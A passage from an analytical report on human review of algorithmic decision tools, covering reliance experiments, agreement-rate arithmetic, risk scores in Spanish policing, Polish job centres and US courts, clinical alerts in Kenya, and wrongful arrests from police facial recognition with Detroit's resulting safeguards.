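A common objection to these measures is that making advice harder to accept only replaces over-reliance with under-reliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gives this some support. In its three experiments, always showing a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the opinion came from other people or another AI. When participants could instead request other people's opinions, over-reliance sometimes fell without a rise in under-reliance.

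Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a measure raises accuracy by a percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by b points when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, overall accuracy improves when

e × a > (1 − e) × b

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by roughly 5 points when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The AI in the experiment was wrong 25% of the time, so overall accuracy barely changed. With a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases, the same forcing would correct about one decision in 100 and spoil nearly five. That could still be worth doing if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than five times as much harm as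 rejecting a right one.

The same calculation supports using friction selectively. If a tool were wrong in 40% of its low-confidence cases, adding friction to those cases alone would produce between four and five more correct decisions per 100. This would need testing, because people might respond differently to occasional friction than to constant friction.

Support that helps people tell good advice from bad can reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, whereas a delay may only make people more hesitant. On the law questions used by Cohen and colleagues, AI-written explanations helped students accept more right answers and recover from more wrong ones.

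### Evidence, weight and the freedom to disagree

A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's recommendation can read the file without being influenced by it. This helps give her independent evidence, which is the first condition for human review to catch a tool's errors. Answering first does not help if the AI has already influenced the file, for example if a risk score influenced the presentence report she reads. Evaluative AI does not provide independent evidence either, because the software still selects and weighs what the user sees.

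Giving advice selectively, showing evidence on several options and letting people experience a tool's errors can all help them give the tool's output the right weight. These methods work best where someone knows how often the tool is wrong and in which cases.

A compulsory delay gives the reviewer time to think about each case, but not more time overall. If she has 200 cases a day, a 30-second wait on each takes 100 minutes. Holding her accountable can encourage her to check, but it can also make her more cautious about overriding the tool if her manager questions only overrides.

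None of these measures gives reviewers the authority to disagree with the AI or protects them from blame when they do. Participants in these experiments could reject the advice without risking their jobs.

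## Records from tools in daily use

Courts, police forces and hospitals often record what a decision-support tool recommended and what staff then decided. These records can cover millions of decisions made over many years by people with real caseloads and managers. They can also show whether staff rely on a tool more or less as they get used to it, which an hour-long experiment cannot do.

### Missing outcomes and agreement rates

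The main drawback of these records is that they don't show what would have happened if the decision had been different. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended if released. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 140 of them reoffend. If the 300 in jail are equally risky, 60 of them would have reoffended. If the judges noticed warning signs that nobody wrote down, the figure might be 150. The records are consistent with both figures, although the judges are much better at identifying risky defendants in the second case.

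*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes several ways to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The simplest is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but this ignores whatever else the judges noticed. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) instead studied a court that assigned cases to judges at random. If a lenient judge releases 80% of defendants and a strict one 60%, the lenient judge's extra releases show how some of the people the strict judge jailed would have behaved. Researchers still have to guess how defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails would have behaved.

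If a court chooses at random which cases come with a score, the number of defendants who would reoffend if released should be about the same with and without scores. If ten fewer released defendants reoffend in the group with scores, judges must have jailed about ten more of the people in that group who would have reoffended. Researchers can therefore compare the errors in the two groups without knowing what any jailed defendant would have done.

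Agreement rates are hard to interpret for a different reason. Suppose staff copy the tool's answer in a share d of cases and judge the rest independently, and that their independent judgment matches the tool's in a share a of cases. The agreement rate in the records is then

A = d + (1 − d) × a

An agreement rate of 95% could mean that staff never copy the tool (if they would match it in 95% of cases on their own), copy it half the time (if they would match it in 90%) or copy it in five cases out of six (if they would match it in 70%). An organisation can estimate how often staff would match the tool on their own by having them judge a random sample of cases without seeing its output.

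### Police officers and job centre staff

Spanish police use software called VioGén to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, cites a 2014 thesis that found officers left the level unchanged in 95% of cases. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report published in The Star, quotes officials giving about the same figure a decade later.

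Eticas concluded that officers were handing their judgment over to the system. That may be true, but the 95% figure partly reflects the rules, which let officers raise the level but not lower it. If officers wanted to raise it in 5% of cases and lower it in 15%, the records would show 95% agreement, even though officers agreed with the system in only 80% of cases.

The records can also hide human influence. The interior ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), which took effect in June 2025, lets officers complete the form as many times as necessary before sending the file to court, within a 72-hour limit. Only the last version goes into the file. An officer who thought the level was too low could change a doubtful answer, and the change would not count as an override.

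The same rules include a version of the one-input claim. Under them, the officer makes the final decision and can agree or disagree with the software, based on the available information and the officer's own knowledge and experience. In practice, the officer can raise the software's risk level but not lower it. That is a reasonable precaution if underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it. But each level comes with compulsory protection measures, so an officer who raises the level also commits the force to more work.

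It is harder to say whether officers should override VioGén more often. According to The Star, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. A judicial review covered 98 women killed by current or former partners after a VioGén assessment, and 55 of them had been rated at negligible or low risk. However, most women in the system have these ratings. According to Eticas, they made up 87% of active cases in 2021.

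Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers at universities in Valencia, compared homicide rates at each of the system's risk levels. Between 2013 and 2015, partners killed 0.01% of women at the lowest level and 0.32% of those at high risk. The levels therefore help distinguish women at greater risk, even though many of the victims were at the lower levels.

An officer would also find it hard to correct the software, because so few flagged cases end in homicide. Since 2019, VioGén has used a separate scale to flag cases that might. In 2024 there were about 11,000 flagged cases in an average month. About 16 of the women killed each year had previously reported their partner. Martínez Garay and colleagues estimate that the scale would flag 13 of these 16 at best, or one homicide for every 846 flagged cases. An officer who tried to pick out that one case would usually be wrong.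 Leaving the risk level unchanged may therefore be sensible in many cases, but then the protection comes mostly from the software and the measures attached to its ratings, and the officer's review adds little.

The missing outcomes are a problem here too. If a woman rated at high risk is not attacked again, the rating may have been too high, or police protection may have worked. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced major changes after questions about the system's effectiveness. The new version removes the lowest level, "no appreciable risk", partly because serious assaults had sometimes followed that rating.

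Poland's job centres used a simpler tool between 2014 and 2019. Clerks entered an unemployed person's answers to a questionnaire, and the software assigned one of three profiles that determined what help the person could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of people got the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. People with the third profile had very limited access to help. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100.

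The clerks accepted the tool's results this often without necessarily believing in it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. HIIG reports that the rules made it hard to change a person's category. Like the judges and lawyers in the Canadian survey, the clerks may therefore have deferred because disagreeing would have made things harder for them. A campaign to make such clerks more sceptical would be pointless, because many already doubted the tool.

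Poland's records could not have shown whether the profiles were right. When someone was denied training because of the third profile and stayed unemployed, there was no evidence of whether the training would have helped them find work.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

American judges often depart from risk scores. In 2003, Virginia introduced a score that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score changed how judges sentenced people but led to no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones. Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less.

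That decline is the opposite of what the research on lapsing attention would predict. But a sentencing judge rarely sees a long run of successes, because she may not learn what became of a defendant for years, if at all. She also still has to hear the case and give reasons, however good the score is.

Virginia's judges systematically departed from the recommendations, probably deliberately in some cases. They were lenient towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. A judge might think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 35-year-old, or that prison would do him more harm. The score measures only risk, so a judge could understand it and still be lenient for these reasons.

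Race is harder to defend as a reason for departing from the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that being black predicted longer sentences than the score recommended. An earlier abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) also reported that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was white. Human judgment, which was supposed to protect defendants from the score's errors, seems to have added a disparity here. Some of the gap could reflect case facts missing from the data.

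Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. That was roughly what the legislature wanted. Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, so the simulation would understate the extra crime if judges had good reasons for imprisoning them.

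In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessments compulsory in decisions about release before trial. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) summarises an earlier study of the results. The tool recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90% of defendants. The share of defendants released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its original level. This is very strong evidence that people don't always do what software recommends.

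Studies disagree about how risk scores affected racial gaps in Kentucky. The study that Green and Chen summarise found no effect. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that, overall, the racial gap in releases grew while the total number of releases did not rise. These findings could differ because the researchers compared different groups. A statewide gap can also reflect where defendants live and which judges they face, while comparing people with similar scores gets closer to how one judge responds to the same recommendation. The institute adds that judges vary widely in how closely they follow such tools, and that human discretion has corrected algorithmic bias in some other places.

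Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city and found that about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers then searched the case reports for an explanation. The judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

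The sample was only 62 judges, so the group of good overriders was tiny and their methods are uncertain. Still, the result is a serious problem for the claim that AI is only one input. All these judges had the authority to disagree with the algorithm, many of them did, and they had information it lacked. For most of them, using that authority and information made decisions worse, because they gave weight to the wrong facts.

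Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared judges with an algorithm they had built. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. They were too lenient towards high-risk people facing a minor charge and too harsh towards low-risk people facing a serious one. In simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges would probably make better decisions if they gave more weight to a tool of that quality.

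Not every tool is that good. Judges would have lost little by largely ignoring the Public Safety Assessment, a simple risk score based on nine factors. The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court tested it in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly releasing and wrongly restricting defendants did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. An analysis of the same trial found that the score's recommendations alone were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions and called for cash bail more often than necessary.

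The 70% figure also shows why agreement rates need a comparison group. If judges would have made the recommended decision in 70% of cases without the score, the score changed nothing. If they would have done so in 40%, the formula above implies that they copied the score in half of all cases. The trial's null result on errors makes heavy copying of a worse tool unlikely, but helpful and harmful changes may have cancelled out.

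Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on them. This fairly describes the average American judge, and it should make critics of these tools more cautious. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies did find small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias.

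### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

The best field evidence that staff can correct a tool's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records in county databases. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores.

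De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. The screeners changed their behaviour once they had the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they followed its recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is better evidence than a high override rate, because the overrides were concentrated where the tool had failed. The fault was not a planned test, so the screeners had no reason to be on their guard. They also had independent information, because they had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the family's history themselves.

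The finding has limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the recalculated score as correct, but it is only a prediction, so a screener who rejected a faulty score did not necessarily make the best decision for the child. The fault also produced scores that conflicted with records the screener could open. A systematic error in the formula, such as overrating the risk in poor families because they have more contact with public services, would create no such conflict and would be much harder to notice.

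### Loss of skill after long use

Human review can protect people over many years only if the reviewers keep the skill they had when the tool arrived. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that industrial operators would lose theirs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss in doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the video during a bowel examination.

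The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

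A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study can't establish that lost skill caused it, because other things changed between the two periods the researchers compared. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using the software in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. If loss of skill were the only change, and the software made up for it, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. A busier schedule or a healthier group of patients would lower both later figures. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, although they could quickly get into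 the habit of waiting for the software to mark something.

A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use the software or not for several months, then have all of them work without it. Until someone does that, loss of skill in colonoscopy is plausible but unproven. A hospital can still check cheaply for a decline, whatever its cause, by having doctors do some examinations unaided and tracking the results.

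### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

A field study in Nairobi shows how much the way a tool is introduced can affect whether people use it well. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics there, worked with OpenAI on a safety check based on one of OpenAI's language models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians who had the check with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

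The software read the clinician's notes at set points during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concern, yellow meant optional advice, and red meant a possible danger that she had to look at. The clinician made her own decisions first, and only a red signal interrupted her. This resembles the designs in which people answer first and get advice selectively.

Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

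The software alone did not produce this result. At first, clinicians with and without access to the alerts left a red signal unresolved in a similar share of visits, around 35% to 40%. Penda then had colleagues promote the tool, gave clinicians feedback on how they used it, and rewarded good use. That share fell to about 20% among clinicians with access and stayed near 40% among those without.

By itself, the fall in red signals would be weak evidence of better care. It is another measure of agreement with the software, and clinicians could reduce the signals by writing notes that satisfied it. If the tool had been worse, the same campaign would have produced over-reliance. The ratings by independent doctors are more convincing, but those doctors also relied on the written record. If the alerts prompted clinicians to write down more of what they had already done, some of the improvement would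 be in the notes rather than the care.

### What separates deference from override

| Setting | What staff did | What disagreement involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish police | Left about 95% of risk levels unchanged | Could only raise the level, which meant more protection work |
| Polish job centres | Changed fewer than 1% of profiles | Rules that made changes difficult |
| Kentucky judges | Granted 35% of defendants a kind of release that the tool recommended for 90% | A decision already within the judge's discretion |
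| Pennsylvania call screeners | Followed wrong scores less often than right ones | A supervisor's approval in some cases |
| Kenyan clinics | Left fewer red alerts unresolved after active promotion | Continuing with the original plan |

The most obvious difference between Kentucky's judges and Poland's job centre clerks is authority. Judges are used to rejecting recommendations from lawyers and probation officers, and are expected by law to explain a sentence in their own words. Clerks work under a manager and follow procedures written by others. Both groups seem to have had doubts about their tools, but only the judges could easily act on those doubts.

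Paperwork also affects overrides, though the Pennsylvania screeners overrode scores even when they needed approval, perhaps because they had strong evidence from the call. Requiring a supervisor's signature probably prevents more overrides when staff have only a vague feeling that something is wrong. That would be useful if such feelings are usually mistaken, as they seem to have been for most of the bail judges, and harmful if they are not.

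Field evidence on workload is limited. Eticas cites an observation that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén when the pandemic increased their work, but gives no figures. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for France's data protection regulator, Barot (2024) reports that people follow an algorithm closely when they have very little time to decide, and are more likely to accept its output if they expect blame for departing from it. Much of the reviewed research is experimental, but both findings fit the settings in which staff hardly ever disagreed with the tool.

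Senior people and experts do not always override software well. Barot describes studies in which experts deferred less to software, and judges are an extreme case. Most of the bail judges would have made better decisions if they had deferred more. Experience seems to make people more willing to disagree with software, but they need to find out how their earlier decisions turned out to know when they should.

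Most of these jobs provide poor and lopsided feedback. A judge who releases a dangerous man may read about it in the newspaper, but she will never learn that a man she jailed was harmless. This could explain why Kentucky's judges resisted a tool that recommended release so often. Over a career, a judge could grow more confident in overriding recommendations for leniency without getting better at it.

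## Case reports from policing, health insurance and military targeting

A case report follows one decision from the software's output to what happened to the person affected, so it can show what other evidence the reviewer had and where it came from. A count of overrides can't show this. American police departments, the insurer UnitedHealth and the Israeli army have stated in writing that software does not make their decisions, but journalists, plaintiffs or former insiders have accused all three of letting it do so.

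### A match and a witness

Police facial recognition software compares an image of a suspect, often a still from a security camera, with a database of mug shots or driving-licence photos. It returns the most similar photos, and an officer or examiner decides whether one of them shows the suspect. Many departments call the result an investigative lead, which officers must corroborate before they arrest anyone.

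The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how a police search using face-matching software went wrong for Christopher Gatlin. In late 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and told police he remembered almost nothing. Months later, a transit detective, Matthew Shute, searched a database of more than 250,000 mug shots using a blurred image of one attacker, whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The city's policy warned officers that results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". The software returned several people, and Shute built a case against one of them, Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the station.

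Officers then showed Feldman photos of six men, including Gatlin. Feldman put Gatlin's photo on the discard pile and pointed to someone else. The detectives did not immediately accept this, and Feldman brought Gatlin's photo back, saying he wasn't sure. A city detective, Matthew Welle, suggested that he picture the two men in stocking caps. Feldman picked Gatlin, and Welle had him circle the photo and sign it.

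That signature was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint, which stated that Gatlin "has been identified" without explaining how. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge watched the body-camera video and immediately threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Shute told Gatlin's lawyer in court that he did not believe this was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

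Feldman, the eyewitness, first chose another man. He changed his mind only after prompting by officers who already believed the software match. The policy required a second basis for the arrest, and this led the officers to produce the eyewitness identification.

Police could prevent this kind of steering by having line-ups run by an officer who doesn't know which photo is the suspect's, but that would not fix a deeper problem. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that the software may find someone who looks so much like the culprit that many witnesses could not tell them apart.

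In an ordinary line-up, police usually suspect a man for a reason other than his face, perhaps because he was nearby or had the stolen goods. If the witness then picks him out, police have learned something new. A witness who guesses has about a one-in-six chance of picking an innocent suspect from a fair line-up of six. If software chose the suspect because he resembles the culprit, that chance is much higher, and the witness's choice mostly repeats the reason police suspected him. In a brief in another Detroit case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) argued that an identification based solely on a facial recognition search is "inherently suggestive".

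Robert Williams's case in Detroit is an even clearer example. Police investigating a 2018 shop theft had security footage of the thief. According to the Post, a state image examiner, Jennifer Coulson, picked Williams out of hundreds of photos returned by the software. She later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern", among other features. After she picked him, Detroit police showed six photos to a shop employee who, according to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit, had not been there during the theft and was trying to identify the man in the video.

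The software, the examiner and the employee were therefore all judging the same footage. A file that listed all three would have looked well supported, but neither the examiner nor the employee had seen the thief in person. The examiner's specialist training may not have helped much. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make false matches with prints that a computer had put at the top of its list.

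### One search that became three investigations

Organisations can also pass on a match without saying that it came from facial recognition. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent an image of the suspect to Crimedex, a national email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with the name and photo of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

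An ACLU (2026) letter quotes the investigator's memo to police in Montgomery County, which disclosed that the suggestion had come from facial recognition software but not who had run the search or how. According to Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, the investigator did not mention the search to police in the other two counties, and told them only that someone had "recognized" Williams as a suspect in the Montgomery investigation.

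The detectives compared photos of Williams and the thief and thought they looked alike. They did not check whether she could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma. They also had the name on a fraudulent cheque but did not investigate it. Williams spent six months in jail.

The Pennsylvania call screeners who resisted miscalculated risk scores had heard the caller's allegations, so they could check the score against them. These detectives could also have obtained independent evidence, but they relied on another look at the same face. Their mistake was failing to collect evidence that might have conflicted with the software, rather than trusting the software over conflicting evidence they had examined.

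This seems to be a common pattern. In the eight wrongful arrests that the Post identified, police failed to check alibis in six cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two (Lazzaro 2025, *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*). On these figures, weak automation bias, in which people don't look at other evidence, was more common than strong automation bias, in which they look at it and defer to the AI anyway. But an officer who considers contrary evidence and says nothing leaves less of a trace than one who defers to it, so the exact split means little.

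The two cases of the strong kind may cast more doubt on the idea that evidence is convincing on its own. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery in 2019 although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. Yu and Wessler give a milder account, in which police did not wait for the DNA and fingerprint results.

### How often this happens

The Post identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 were too sparse to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, spread across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. Police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in one report.

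The finding is good evidence that written rules often fail to produce corroboration. It does not show that two-thirds of facial recognition arrests lack other evidence, because a department counts among the 15 whether it made an uncorroborated arrest once or every week. Nobody knows how the departments that shared good records differ from the rest. Police may also arrest the right person without corroboration. The Post found four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky, and one of the people arrested pleaded guilty to theft.

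Yu and Wessler counted fourteen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States by April 2026. At least seven followed line-ups that the facial recognition match had tainted. The ACLU campaigns against police use of the technology and has represented several of the people arrested, but it gives each person's name, the police force and the date, so others can check the cases.

The list is certainly incomplete. Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in June 2021, was added almost five years later. The list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence arrested in 2024. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, has since reported another case, involving the Jacksonville sheriff's office. Most states do not explicitly require police to disclose that they used the software, so a defendant who pleads guilty or whose case collapses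 early may never learn that it was used.

It also leaves out Jason Vernau, whom the Post includes. Miami police jailed him for three days over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had identified him correctly, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. He had been in the branch that day to cash a legitimate $1,500 cheque. Checking the time on the transaction would have helped him, but making the software more accurate would not.

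Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many arrests follow. Clearview AI, which makes one of the leading programs, told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools. The fourteen wrongful arrests on the list could be a tiny fraction of all arrests that follow a search, or there could be many more that nobody has reported. In laboratory tests, the software is almost perfect with clear photos, but the Post reports that nobody has independently tested it the way police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

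Without the software, Gatlin would almost certainly have stayed free, since the detectives had run out of leads and nothing else connected him to the attack. The software's effect on policing as a whole is less clear. Mistaken witness identifications contributed to 986 American exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, and police were making such mistakes long before they had facial recognition. Police also credit the software with solving difficult cases, which a list of wrongful arrests leaves out.

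The investigation of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol is an example of better corroboration. Federal investigators used facial recognition but also gathered phone location data and social media posts, and the cases led to more than 1,200 convictions. Phone companies record a phone's location whether or not anyone later runs a face search. Investigators may use a match to choose whose records to request, but those records can still clear the person.

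*Biometric Update*, a trade publication, drew a different lesson from the Post's work. Its article *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* argues that the police are usually at fault, and that the software is if anything too good at finding people who look like the suspect. This is a fair defence of the software in several of these cases, but it doesn't support the claim that AI is only one input among many, because that claim depends on the police doing their job properly.

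### When the rule already existed

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered a lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective. The plaintiff, Osorio, was suing over his own arrest for cheque fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Florence's policy already treated facial recognition only as a source of leads and did not let it establish identity on its own. A policy text from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) includes a similar principle, that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

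Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss *Osorio v. Kilmer*, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage of the case, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling means that Osorio's allegations would support a claim if true, but a later court could still find them false.

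The judge also found "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. The magistrate who reviews a warrant application is a second human check on the software, but she normally sees only what the officer submits. Her approval therefore adds little if he writes that he has identified the suspect without explaining how.

Robert Dillon's lawsuit makes a similar allegation about a warrant in Florida. Police accused Dillon, who lives in Fort Myers, of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the warrant application omitted the poor quality of the image and a licence-plate search indicating that his vehicles had not been in the county around that time. It also allegedly omitted that the suspect was reportedly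 a "regular" at the restaurant, which would be implausible for someone living on the other side of the state. If so, police had independent evidence but did not give it to the person deciding whether to issue the warrant.

Courts have differed in how they treat such omissions. In Ohio, a trial judge suppressed evidence from a search after a detective relied on a match and, in the ACLU's view, concealed it. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025 and sent the case back.

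Jason Killinger is suing over his arrest in Reno, Nevada. According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that in this case there was none. He may not have known about the requirement when he made the arrest, but if he did, another reminder that a match is only a lead would have made no difference. Florence's prosecutor, Louis Kelly, gave the Post a different explanation for such arrests, which is that officers must be free to use common sense in identifying suspects, and comparing two faces probably feels like common sense to the officer doing it.

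### Detroit's stricter rule

Detroit has gone further than calling a match a lead. BridgeDetroit reports that the city's police board approved its first facial recognition policy in 2019, which barred arrests based solely on a match. But in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police department said that only general policies applied when officers arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, and that a specific policy with three sign-offs came later. Either way, the city had a facial recognition policy by February 2023, when police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking.

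A rule against relying on the match alone is easy to satisfy with a line-up. Williams's lawsuit led to a settlement that closes this gap. Detroit paid him $300,000 without admitting liability, and the settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Its main rules on matches and line-ups are:

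- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a match and a line-up identification. They need additional independent, reliable evidence.
- They need an independent and reliable reason to hold a line-up in the first place.
- The line-up may not include a photo that came from the facial recognition search, and the officer running it must not know which photo shows the suspect.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead.
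- Any warrant request must include the lead report, with the original image and the flaws that might make the result unreliable.

The report must also explain that a result is always false if the culprit has no photo in the database. This is more useful than a general warning about accuracy because it gives the detective a specific reason to doubt even a striking resemblance. A magistrate should see this explanation too, because the report must be attached. The court can enforce the settlement for four years.

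Detroit police have since almost stopped using the software. The figures below come from BridgeDetroit and Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

| Year | Searches |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The new policy, which the department credits for the fall, can't explain all of it. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 42 searches by the end of May 2024, when the board approved the new rules. They ran only 28 in all of 2024, so the decline must have begun before the approval. Publicity over Woodruff's arrest may have contributed.

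About 60% of the search requests in 2020 produced a possible match, compared with one of the nine searches in 2025. Examiners may now reject weak matches they would once have forwarded, though nine searches are too few to be sure.

Detectives may be running fewer face searches because they must find independent evidence anyway, so a search saves them less work. That would suggest they had been using the software partly as a shortcut. They may also be avoiding useful searches because of the paperwork, leaving some violent crimes unsolved. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches have led to arrests or convictions, so it can't tell these explanations apart.

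The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) recorded no searches that violated policy that year up to 28 December. This is reassuring about the searches, but what police did with the leads matters more. The settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants since 2017 to establish which had independent supporting evidence. The department has confirmed that it completed the audit but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. Such an audit could show how many of all the arrests that followed a match lacked independent evidence, which the case reports do not show.

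*Arrested by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the Post's investigation, describes police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly getting round local bans by asking nearby forces to run searches for them. Detroit's police can also ask the Michigan State Police for searches, but they include these in their reports to the board.

### A forecast with a staff target

In health insurance, the main dispute is whether staff were free to disagree with the AI tool. nH Predict is software that forecasts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used it for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of America's public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth calls the tool a guide that helps it tell families and care providers what a patient may need. It denies using the tool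 to decide coverage, and says it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan.

In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's forecast, after an earlier target of 3%. Their reporting, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, cast doubt on the claim that the forecast was only one input among many.

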